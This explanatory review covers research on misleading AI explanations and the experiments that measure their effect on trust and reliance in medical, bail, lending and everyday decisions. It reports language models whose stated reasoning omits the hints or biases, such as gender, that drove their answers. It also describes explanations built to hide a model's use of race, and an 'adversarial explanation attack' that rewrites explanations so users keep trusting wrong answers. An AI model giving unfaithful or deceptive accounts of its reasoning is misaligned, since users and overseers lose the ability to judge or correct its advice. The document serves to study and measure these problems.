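# How misleading AI explanations affect trust and decisions at high and low stakes

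## What makes an AI explanation misleading, and what makes a decision high-stakes?

AI systems that advise people often give reasons for their advice. For example, a program that reads medical images may name a disease and point to the features that suggest it, and a chatbot may recommend a job candidate and list her strengths. The reasons should help the user decide whether to follow the advice, but sometimes they mislead the user. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless mole that an AI system labelled a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The system's stated reason was "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

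The photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that can look like a melanoma. The explanation still sounds right to someone without medical training, and asymmetry really is one of the signs doctors look for in a melanoma. The explanation also played no part in the diagnosis. One model classified the photograph, and the researchers then gave its diagnosis to a separate system, GPT-4V, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person, but not to check whether it was correct. GPT-4V is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write fluent explanations in plain language, and it can also process images.

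In this case, the advice is the word "melanoma" and the explanation is the sentence about the two halves. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

### Forms of explanation

An explanation is anything a system shows the user as the reason for its advice, and many explanations are not sentences. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the system's output, so a doctor might see the border of a mole in red. A list of weighted factors does a similar job for records and forms, showing a loan officer, for example, that income raised the score and missed payments lowered it. Other systems retrieve similar cases. In the dermatology experiment, these were pictures with the same label the system had just assigned, so a wrong "melanoma" label came with pictures of melanomas that seemed to support it.

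LLMs write out their reasons as text, usually after they have produced the answer. They can also write step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The evidence is mixed on whether this reasoning is a record of how the model reached its answer, although it looks like one.

### Mistaken, unfaithful and deceptive explanations

An explanation is misleading if it tends to leave the user with a false belief about the case or the AI, even if nobody intended this and the explanation contains no false statements.

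The text about the mole is a mistaken explanation because it unintentionally misleads and supports wrong advice. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs. More often, it relied on criteria that the picture met only partly or not clearly. A reader who checked the text line by line might have found little to object to and still wrongly believed that the mole was cancerous.

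An unfaithful explanation misrepresents how the system reached its advice, even if the advice is right. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials the model picked the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. Then the researchers swapped only the genders. If the choice had depended on age and skills, the model should still have favored the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it picked the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, and one of its explanations now praised her life experience. None of the explanations, before or after the swap, mentioned gender.

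An explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls it incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that did not. The nursing explanations were at least incomplete. Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness with a score. For each factor in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers change when the factor changes, and how often its explanations cite that factor. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations most often cite the factors that most affect the answers.

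Judging whether an explanation is misleading requires knowing what influenced the model's answer, and the explanation alone can't show that. The usual method is to change one part of the input and ask again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply it to a programming error. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B, an LLM from Google, misstated the range of numbers a small function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar test, in which drawing blue and purple dots on pictures of skin confirmed that such markings influence how AI models classify skin lesions. An explanation based on a lesion's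 borders and colour could leave out that influence. Few users could run such a test on the advice they receive.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes leaves out what drove its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. The analysis kept only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had evidently mattered. The step-by-step reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

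So in roughly three cases out of ten, the reasoning did not mention something that had changed the answer. Ordinary users are probably told even less often, because many products show the final answer but hide or shorten the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgment in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of answer texts.

These rates are uncertain. A second method of classifying the same cases put the overall figure at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young's hints were also blunter than those in an earlier test, which found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which would mean that counting mentions overstates the problem. But other evidence,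 which doesn't depend on whether models mention hints, also suggests that their stated reasoning can be unfaithful. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. Reasoning that barely changes when the answer reverses seems unlikely to have produced that answer.

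Deceptive explanations are misleading on purpose, whether a person intends to mislead or a system has instructions to. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) defines an "adversarial explanation attack", in which the attacker changes only the reasons given, not the model, the question or the displayed answer, so that users keep trusting a wrong answer. In one scenario, an intruder could alter the central template that sets a clinical support tool's explanation style. In another, someone could intercept and reword a financial assistant's text as it passes through intermediary software before reaching the screen.

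An explanation can fit more than one label, because "deceptive" refers to the intent behind it and "unfaithful" means that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. The text on the mole was mistaken, and it was also unfaithful because GPT-4V had no access to how the other model reached its verdict.

### Right advice, wrong reasons

Bad explanations often accompany correct advice. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks LLM reasoning one step at a time, found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. "Unfaithful" here means that the supplied text does not support the step, not that the step misreports the model's own process. In some cases the model drew on memorised knowledge that happened to be right, and in others it made an error and then corrected it.

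In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues deliberately paired some of a simulated AI's correct answers with misleading explanations. In one logic puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong. The AI correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when in fact they were all names of flowers. Twenty-two master's students worked through 19 puzzles of various kinds. The AI was right on 13, giving a misleading explanation for six and a sound one for seven. The students did significantly worse on the six, even though the AI's answers were correct in both sets, and their confidence did not differ significantly. Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students never noticed anything wrong with the explanations. That is plausible, but the study is small, and the two sets contained different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from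 difficulty.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is how far people say or believe they can depend on an AI. Reliance is what they do, usually measured by whether they follow its advice. The two can differ, as when someone in a hurry follows a system they rate poorly. Advice can be right or wrong, and a user can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
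|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A person who accepts the false melanoma label is overrelying. A person who notices that the reason about colours is silly, and so rejects the correct answer "flowers", is underrelying. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where a plausible explanation leads people to accept wrong advice, and "XAI halo effect" (XAI is explainable AI) for cases where a poor explanation leads them to reject right advice. Trust or reliance is calibrated when it is higher for right advice than for wrong. How often people follow advice overall is a poor measure of calibration, because a user who accepts everything scores perfectly whenever the AI is right. Experiments therefore need separate measures for the two rows of the table.

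### How explanations became a suspect

Many accurate models are "black boxes" whose workings users cannot inspect. According to *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), explainable AI was originally meant to calibrate trust, so that people would trust a system only where trust was warranted. By about 2020 there was experimental evidence that explanations could make trust less calibrated.

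Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied bail decisions, in which a judge must guess whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. They asked law students which facts a model making this prediction should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of facts it should not use. They then built a model that used both and wrote explanations of it as simple if-then rules. One explanation left out race and gender and used prior jail terms and missed court dates instead. It still matched the model's predictions in 98.2% of test cases, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that the match can be perfect. If a forbidden fact and a permitted fact always go together, a model can use the forbidden one while its explanation uses the permitted one, and both will give the same prediction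 in every case.

Forty-one of the students then saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rules said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation with the acceptable facts swapped in. When the explanation just left out race and gender, 70% said yes, and when it kept them in, 10% did. Each figure is based on only about ten people, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise. Lakkaraju and Bastani define an explanation as misleading when it leads users to a different verdict from the one the model deserves, and two of the three explanations met that definition. The study measured trust, and none of the students had to act on the model's advice.

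Social scientists had found that people like explanations that are selective, contrast options, use few statistics and sound conversational. Masters and colleagues took these findings, which designers read as a guide to good explanations, and read them as a guide to deception. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed the travel time of each option. An AI agent then recommended a route that served its own interests, typically a longer one, and they chose again. One agent gave them a stream of true but useless remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. Each of these changed people's choice more than 43% of the time. An agent that used formulas changed it 15% of the time, and one that flattered the driver's "discerning taste" 18%. Of the 50 people, 44 switched at least once. When the recommendation came with no explicit explanation,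 in a plain table that ranked the routes by speed, it changed choices 10.7% of the time. The table also made the better route easier to spot, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference.

### Stakes, and what travels with them

The stakes of a decision are how much harm a wrong choice would do, whether to the person deciding or to someone else. A wrong route wastes a few minutes, but a wrong bail decision can keep a person in jail for months before trial, or release someone who goes on to commit another crime. Hardly any of that harm falls on the judge. The harm can also depend on the direction of the error. Mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma leads to a fright and perhaps a needless biopsy, while missing a melanoma can be fatal.

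The stakes of a decision depend on its consequences, not on the field of work. In business, screening out a qualified applicant may change the course of a career, and a bad enough loan can ruin a borrower. Some medical decisions, such as choosing between two equivalent brands of sticking plaster, make no difference to the patient.

Difficulty is also separate from stakes. Working out a drug dose from body weight is simple arithmetic, but a mistake can do serious harm, whereas failing to solve a very hard chess problem harms no one. Expertise belongs to the person rather than the decision. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Checkability is how easily the user can find out, with the time and knowledge at hand, whether the advice is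 right. The drivers could check the recommended route against the times on the map, yet many were still persuaded to give up the faster one. A lay person looking at a mole has nothing comparable to check against.

In practice, these factors tend to occur together. A hospital diagnosis is often high-stakes, difficult, made by an expert and hard to verify on the spot. If doctors reading scans respond to bad explanations differently from shoppers guessing prices, any of the four factors could be responsible. Some studies separate one factor from the others. Xu and colleagues gave medical students and practising doctors the same diagnostic task, which holds difficulty fixed while expertise varies. Isolating stakes would take an experiment that changes only the consequences of being wrong, which is hard to arrange in medicine. The participants who judged the photographs of moles did so online,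 and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

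## How do experiments measure the effect of a misleading explanation?

Most experiments on AI advice use a procedure from older research on human advisers, known as the judge-advisor system. The participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then judges the case again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied it to hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half made up by paid writers. About 200 people recruited online worked through 16 reviews each, in these steps:

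1. The participant read the review, called it genuine or fake, and rated their own confidence.
2. The AI's verdict appeared. Half of the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw the review with the most influential words highlighted.
3. The participant judged the review again, free to keep or change the first answer.

Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment, and they didn't learn which answers were right until the end. The experiment randomly chose which participants saw the highlighted words, so a reliable difference between the groups should come from the explanations.

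The first judgment is meant to show what the person would have done without the AI. Without it, when someone agrees with the AI that a fake review is genuine, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed their mind or they already thought so. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may cling to their first guess, and that many workplaces show the AI's output straight away. An experiment with a first judgment could therefore make people look more resistant to bad advice than they would be at work. The two-step procedure is still the usual choice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used it, while four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

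### Why a study needs four cells

To tell whether an explanation misled people, a study needs to compare a group that sees wrong advice with the explanation to a group that sees the same advice without it. If 60% of the first group follow the advice, just as many might have followed it without the explanation. The study also needs right advice with and without explanations, to find out whether explanations make people follow wrong advice in particular or all advice. The percentages in this table are invented.

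| Share of advice that people follow | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 70% | 85% |
| **AI is wrong** | 40% | 60% |

The difference across each row is the effect of the explanation, which here is 15 points for right advice and 20 for wrong advice. The difference down each column measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is 30 points without explanations and 25 with them, so the explanations made people slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

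*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested right and wrong LLM answers, each with and without an explanation. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the LLM's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Reporting only an overall score can hide this kind of pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people spot errors.

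Some experiments don't test every combination of conditions. Fan and colleagues, who studied adversarial explanations, compared right answers with wrong ones, but every answer came with an explanation. Their experiment can show whether people trust wrong answers as much as right ones when both are explained, but not how much trust the explanations added.

Even a design with four cells can't separate the effect of the explanation's quality from the effect of the advice's quality, because right advice usually comes with a sound explanation and wrong advice with a mistaken one. To separate them, a study also has to pair right advice with bad reasons, as Cabitza and colleagues did in the puzzle about flowers.

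### Measures of reliance

The two basic measures are error rates, one for each row of the table.

*Overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice*

*Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice*

In the invented table, explanations raise overreliance from 40% to 60% and lower underreliance from 30% to 15%.

These rates don't distinguish people the AI influenced from people who happened to agree with it. Someone who believed the wrong answer before the AI gave it counts as overrelying, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that use only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right.

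*Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person starts out wrong, gets right advice and adopts it ÷ all cases where the person starts out wrong and gets right advice*

*Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person starts out right, gets wrong advice and keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts out right and gets wrong advice*

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. RSR comes closest to measuring whether people were misled, because a low value means that wrong advice overturned many correct judgments. In the hotel experiment, explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The highlighted words may therefore have helped people accept corrections, with no clear sign that they misled anyone.

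RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on the features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 percentage points. Researchers who measured only RAIR would have missed this drop and recommended the examples.

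RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If both are wrong, a persuasive explanation might make the person more confident in the mistake, and neither measure would capture that change. Both measures can also depend on few observations. Participants in the hotel experiment each saw eight pieces of wrong advice and, on their own, judged only about 55% of reviews correctly, so RSR was probably based on four or five reviews per person.

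Many studies also report simpler figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction (the share of final decisions that match the AI's) and the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the AI's answer). Neither depends on whether the AI was right, so neither measures how accurate people's decisions were. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), by Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, calculates that if an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which cases they follow.

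A more basic objection is that following wrong advice isn't always a mistake in judgment. If an AI is right nine times in ten and you are right six times in ten, following it is sensible, even on the occasion when it is wrong. The usual definition still counts that occasion as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. On this definition, people overrely if, when they disagree with the AI, they side with it more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The paper divides their shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. It measures both in lost payoff, so that a serious error counts for more than a trivial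 one. To use this method, researchers need to know how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, which a small experiment can estimate only roughly.

### Measures of trust and belief

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Fan and colleagues asked participants to rate each answer from 1 to 7 and defined a "trust miscalibration gap".

*Trust miscalibration gap = average trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations − average trust in right answers with honest explanations*

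A gap of zero means that people trusted false answers as much as true ones. If their trust were calibrated, they would trust false answers less, and the gap would be clearly negative. The gap also doesn't measure decisions, because a participant can rate an answer 5 out of 7 and still refuse to act on it.

Stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour. In the hotel experiment it was nearly the same in both groups, 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although RAIR differed by nine points. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that someone can trust an adviser in general but think a particular recommendation is wrong. According to Schoeffer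 and colleagues, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can also make people rely on an AI more or less than they trust it.

Another approach is to ask people how likely they think each answer is, and to pay them in a way that rewards honest reporting. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had medical students divide 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The students were paid in yuan according to a quadratic scoring rule.

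*Payment = 2 − [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (p₅ − x₅)²]*

Here p is the probability the student gives to a drug, and x is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. A student earns 2 yuan for putting all the points on the correct drug, nothing for putting them all on a wrong one, and 1.2 yuan for spreading them evenly.

Under this rule, students who want the highest average payment always do best by reporting their true beliefs, because exaggerating loses more than it gains on average. For example, a student might be 70% sure that one drug is correct and give another the remaining 30%. Reporting those probabilities earns 1.82 yuan if the first drug is correct and 1.02 if the second is, for an expected 1.58. Claiming to be certain of the first drug earns 2 yuan if it is correct and nothing otherwise, for an expected 1.40.

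Belief reports pick up changes that a yes-or-no decision hides. An explanation that cuts a student's confidence in the correct drug from 90% to 60% has done some harm, even though the student would still prescribe it. But such a shift in belief may never lead to a wrong prescription. The rule also works less well for cautious people, who may spread their points more evenly than their beliefs justify to avoid earning nothing.

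### When better accuracy does more harm

To turn the invented percentages above into a full example, suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and each case has two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| Out of 100 cases | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected (error) | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong advice followed (error) | 8 | 12 |
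| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 |
| **Correct decisions** | **68** | **76** |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 68 to 76, which most studies would count as a success, but people also follow wrong advice in 12 cases instead of 8. They are also slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, as the shrinking gap in the first table showed. Accuracy improves only because people follow the AI in 80 cases instead of 64, and most of its advice is right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn about this effect. Someone who accepted all the advice without looking at it would do better still, with 80 correct decisions.

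Whether the explanations help overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let F be the harm from following wrong advice and R the harm from rejecting right advice. The total harm is 8F + 24R without explanations and 12F + 12R with them. Explanations add four errors of the first kind and remove twelve of the second, so they do net harm when 4F is greater than 12R, or when F is more than three times R. If F is twice R, explanations reduce the total from 40R to 36R. If F is ten times R, with the same error counts, they increase it from 104R to 132R.

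Higher stakes don't automatically change how the harm of following wrong advice compares with the harm of rejecting right advice. If both harms double, their ratio stays the same. The two errors can also lead to the same final mistake. A doctor can miss a melanoma by following wrong advice that a mole is harmless or by rejecting right advice that it is cancer. The harms differ when the two errors tend to affect different patients. For example, the AI's mistakes might mostly be missed melanomas, while the right advice that doctors reject might mostly be "harmless", which leads to unnecessary biopsies. To weight errors by harm, researchers need to record which mistakes people made as well as how many.

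The break-even ratio also depends on how good the AI is.

*Break-even ratio = (share of advice that is right × fall in underreliance) ÷ (share of advice that is wrong × rise in overreliance)*

In the example, this ratio is (0.80 × 0.15) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20) = 3. If the AI were right in 95% of cases and people followed it at the same rates, the ratio would be about 14. If it were right only half the time, the ratio would be 0.75. Explanations would then do harm even if both errors were equally serious, because accuracy would fall from 65% to 62.5%.

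### Three ways to vary the stakes

In the example, people behave the same way whatever the stakes, but they might act differently when more depends on the decision. To test that, researchers have to change the stakes, which they can do by paying more for correct answers, describing more serious consequences, or comparing different fields of work.

Paying participants for accuracy means they lose something when they are wrong, and researchers can raise the stakes without changing the cases. But the sums are usually small, and a larger bonus may make people nervous as well as careful. The loss also falls on the person deciding, whereas a doctor's error mostly hurts the patient. Khanna and colleagues got a little closer to medicine by donating more to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, when the students were more accurate. This made the task more lifelike, but all the students worked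 under the same arrangement, so the study couldn't measure the effect of stakes.

A fictional scenario can raise the imagined stakes much further. Two groups can look at the same images with the same AI, while one group reads that the disease is mild and the other that it is deadly. The difficulty of the task, the participants' expertise and how easily the AI's answers can be checked stay the same. However, participants know that nobody is ill. The scenario can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Someone who reads that a disease is deadly may diagnose it more readily to be safe. That would look like overreliance when the AI wrongly reports the disease, and like healthy scepticism when the AI misses it. Researchers can check for this by analysing the two kinds of wrong advice separately.

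Varying both the payment and the story makes the contrast between groups stronger but harder to interpret. In *Raising the Stakes* (2026), Johnson gave one group a larger bonus, a stricter accuracy target for keeping it and a more frightening disease, so no difference between the groups can be traced to any one of these changes.

Comparing fields of work captures real differences in stakes, but the fields also differ in nearly every other way. Raees and Papangelis contrast an email to one's boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, with judging the mood of a tweet, where a mistake hardly matters. People may well rely on AI differently in the two tasks, but the stakes need not be the reason, since most people also know a lot about their boss and nothing about the tweet's author.

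Experiments test the effect of stakes better when they change only the payment or only the story participants are told, and keep the cases the same. Even then, the consequences are far less serious than those of a real diagnosis.

### Artificial advice and stand-in users

Experimenters need to control how often the AI's advice is wrong, and they can't rely on a real system to make mistakes when the experiment needs them. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. Kim and colleagues prepared their responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and presented them as the work of an LLM called "Theta". It is also easy to produce an explanation for a chosen answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) had ChatGPT explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive.

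Prepared responses make comparisons cleaner because every participant sees the same material, but they don't let participants ask follow-up questions or challenge an answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT itself and could do both, which might help some users discover a mistaken explanation.

Even when they use a working AI, researchers often choose cases so that it fails more than it normally would. Schemmer and colleagues used a hotel-review model that was 86% accurate, but picked reviews on which it was right half the time. Jakubik and colleagues' lending model was 85% accurate but was right on only eight of the 12 loan applications they showed. In Fan and colleagues' study, 30 of 40 answers were wrong. Researchers select cases this way because, at 86% accuracy, 16 reviews would contain only about two errors, too few to measure overreliance. Khanna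 and colleagues kept the AI's natural accuracy of 73.4%, but most systems worth deploying are more accurate than that.

A high AI error rate distorts the results in at least two ways. First, the overall accuracy figures don't apply to a better system, as the break-even ratios show. Second, people may notice the errors and become suspicious. Average trust in Fan and colleagues' study fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 tasks. Users of an AI that is nearly always right have less reason to be suspicious, so these experiments may underestimate how often they would accept a rare mistake.

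The participants are usually stand-ins for real users too. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. They suit tasks like judging hotel reviews, which ordinary people do read, but suit lending or diagnosis much less. Crowd workers lack the knowledge to spot a bad medical explanation, but they also lack a professional's workload, legal liability and habit of using the system every day. These differences could raise or lower overreliance, so researchers can't simply adjust a result from crowd workers up or down to fit doctors.

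### Deceiving participants

Researchers can't tell people beforehand that an explanation will be misleading, because the warning would change what they want to measure. So participants usually agree to take part in a study of AI advice without knowing its full purpose. Some studies also give participants false information. Johnson told participants that their bonus depended on their accuracy, when everyone would receive the full £4.50. Afterwards he explained the deception and asked them to reconfirm their consent. The university's ethics board had approved the study, and because everyone received the full bonus, no one lost money by being assigned to the harder terms.

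When a study deceives participants about facts, the debriefing should give the correct answers as well as reveal that some of the advice was wrong. Some questions in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study were about health or law, and a person who accepts a wrong answer could act on it later. Giving the correct answers may matter most for students, who could carry convincing but false medical reasoning into their training.

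An ethics board would be very unlikely to let researchers give doctors deliberately misleading explanations about patients they were treating, because debriefing the doctors afterward can't undo harm to a patient. Experiments on doctors therefore use past cases or invented patients, and the doctors generally know that a mistake will harm nobody.

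## Why do people believe a wrong explanation?

An LLM can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, because it writes from what it has concluded about the case, and its prose is no clumsier when that conclusion is false. Khanna and colleagues argue that this is why people believe mistaken explanations. Readers take a well-argued reason as a sign that the answer is right, but how well an LLM argues for an answer doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

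Trusting explanations makes some sense between people. Khanna and colleagues cite work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, who found that when people explain their answers to financial questions to one another, the explanations help true answers spread more than false ones. People who are right tend to give richer explanations, while those who are unsure hesitate and hedge. Someone who has learned to listen for these signals could easily be misled by an AI system that doesn't give them.

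### A model of fluent persuasion

Suppose a medical student has to choose among five drugs and thinks each is equally likely to be correct. An AI that is right 73% of the time recommends one of them. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, the student should now be 73% sure that this drug is correct. Khanna and colleagues represent an explanation as an extra weight, w, on the recommended drug.

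*Belief in the recommended drug = (p × μ × w) ÷ [(p × μ × w) + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]*

*w = exp(λ × q)*

Here p is the student's belief in the drug before the advice, and μ is the AI's accuracy. q is the explanation's quality as the student perceives it, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the student responds to that quality. For a student who ignores explanations, λ is 0 and the weight is 1, so the belief is the ordinary 73%. A weight of about 2.7 raises the belief to 88%, as if the AI were right 88% of the time.

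The model works only if the weight, w, applies to the recommended drug alone. In the model's most general form, w multiplies the likelihood of every option. Since w doesn't depend on which drug is correct, it would then cancel out, and explanations would have no effect. The more specific formula above avoids this problem and matches the verbal argument.

A fixed weight multiplies the odds, so it moves some beliefs much further than others. A weight of 2 raises a 50% belief to 67%, but a 96% belief to only 98%. Explanations should therefore matter most to people who are still undecided after seeing the advice alone.

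### What happened to the medical students

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 paid decisions. Half of the students saw explanations. Within each half, some saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, so there were four groups of about 64.

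The students were choosing a medicine, although the paper describes these decisions as diagnoses. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug for abnormal blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation compared three of his four test results with recommended levels and described atorvastatin as a first-line drug for very high-risk patients. A student would need some knowledge of pharmacology to find fault with this explanation.

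Accuracy in this table is the average probability that students placed on the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| **AI is wrong** | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the net gain from explanations was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same for a worse AI, explanations would do net harm once its accuracy fell below 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. But the effects would probably change, because people who knew an AI was often wrong would presumably discount its reasons as well as its answers.

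The 44% threshold also depends on uncertain estimates. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the threshold at 52%. A regression in the later draft puts the loss at 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.6. That range makes the direction of the harm fairly clear but leaves its size uncertain.

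The results also depended on which drug students first favoured. Among those who favoured the correct drug and then received wrong advice, explanations cut the final probability they gave the correct drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. Among those who favoured a wrong drug and then received correct advice, explanations raised it from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student and the AI were both right, or both wrong, explanations changed accuracy by about one point. This roughly matches the model's prediction that shifts are large for beliefs in the middle of the range and small near the ends.

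But most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself, since the figure was already only 35.7% for students who began with the right answer and saw no explanation.

### How much the explanations added

To measure overreliance, Khanna and colleagues work backwards from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would justify it. A student who goes from 30% to 85% on a drug after the AI recommends it has behaved as if the AI were right about 77% of the time. (The paper gives about 85% for this example, but its formula gives 77%.)

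| Accuracy implied by students' changes of mind | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| **AI is wrong** | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that 88.2% is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. However, students who saw no explanation were already 10.9 points above it, so the explanations account for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points. In the model, the weight of 2.7 is the product of about 1.9 for the bare advice and 1.4 for the explanation. The model does not account for the first factor, since it sets the weight of unexplained advice at 1.

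The first part may not have been a mistake either, because the instructions told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, and a guess of 84% is consistent with that. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, because everyone read the same instructions.

Explanations also made students more certain, both when the AI was right (from 0.890 to 0.922) and when it was wrong (from 0.840 to 0.886). The scale runs from 0.2, when points are spread evenly over the five drugs, to 1, when all the points are on one drug. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong drug may be less likely to ask a colleague.

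None of this shows that fluency was the cause. The model assumes that right and wrong explanations are equally fluent, and the study doesn't report ratings of their quality. The explanations also contained medical facts, and a student might reasonably give some weight to a fact she didn't know. A direct test would keep the facts the same and vary only how well the text reads.

### Which students lost the most

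Khanna and colleagues also split the students at the median on competence (how often their first answers were correct) and on confidence (how certain they were of those answers).

| Student's first answers | Effect when AI is right (points) | Effect when AI is wrong (points) | Net effect at 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More competent, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
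| Less competent, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

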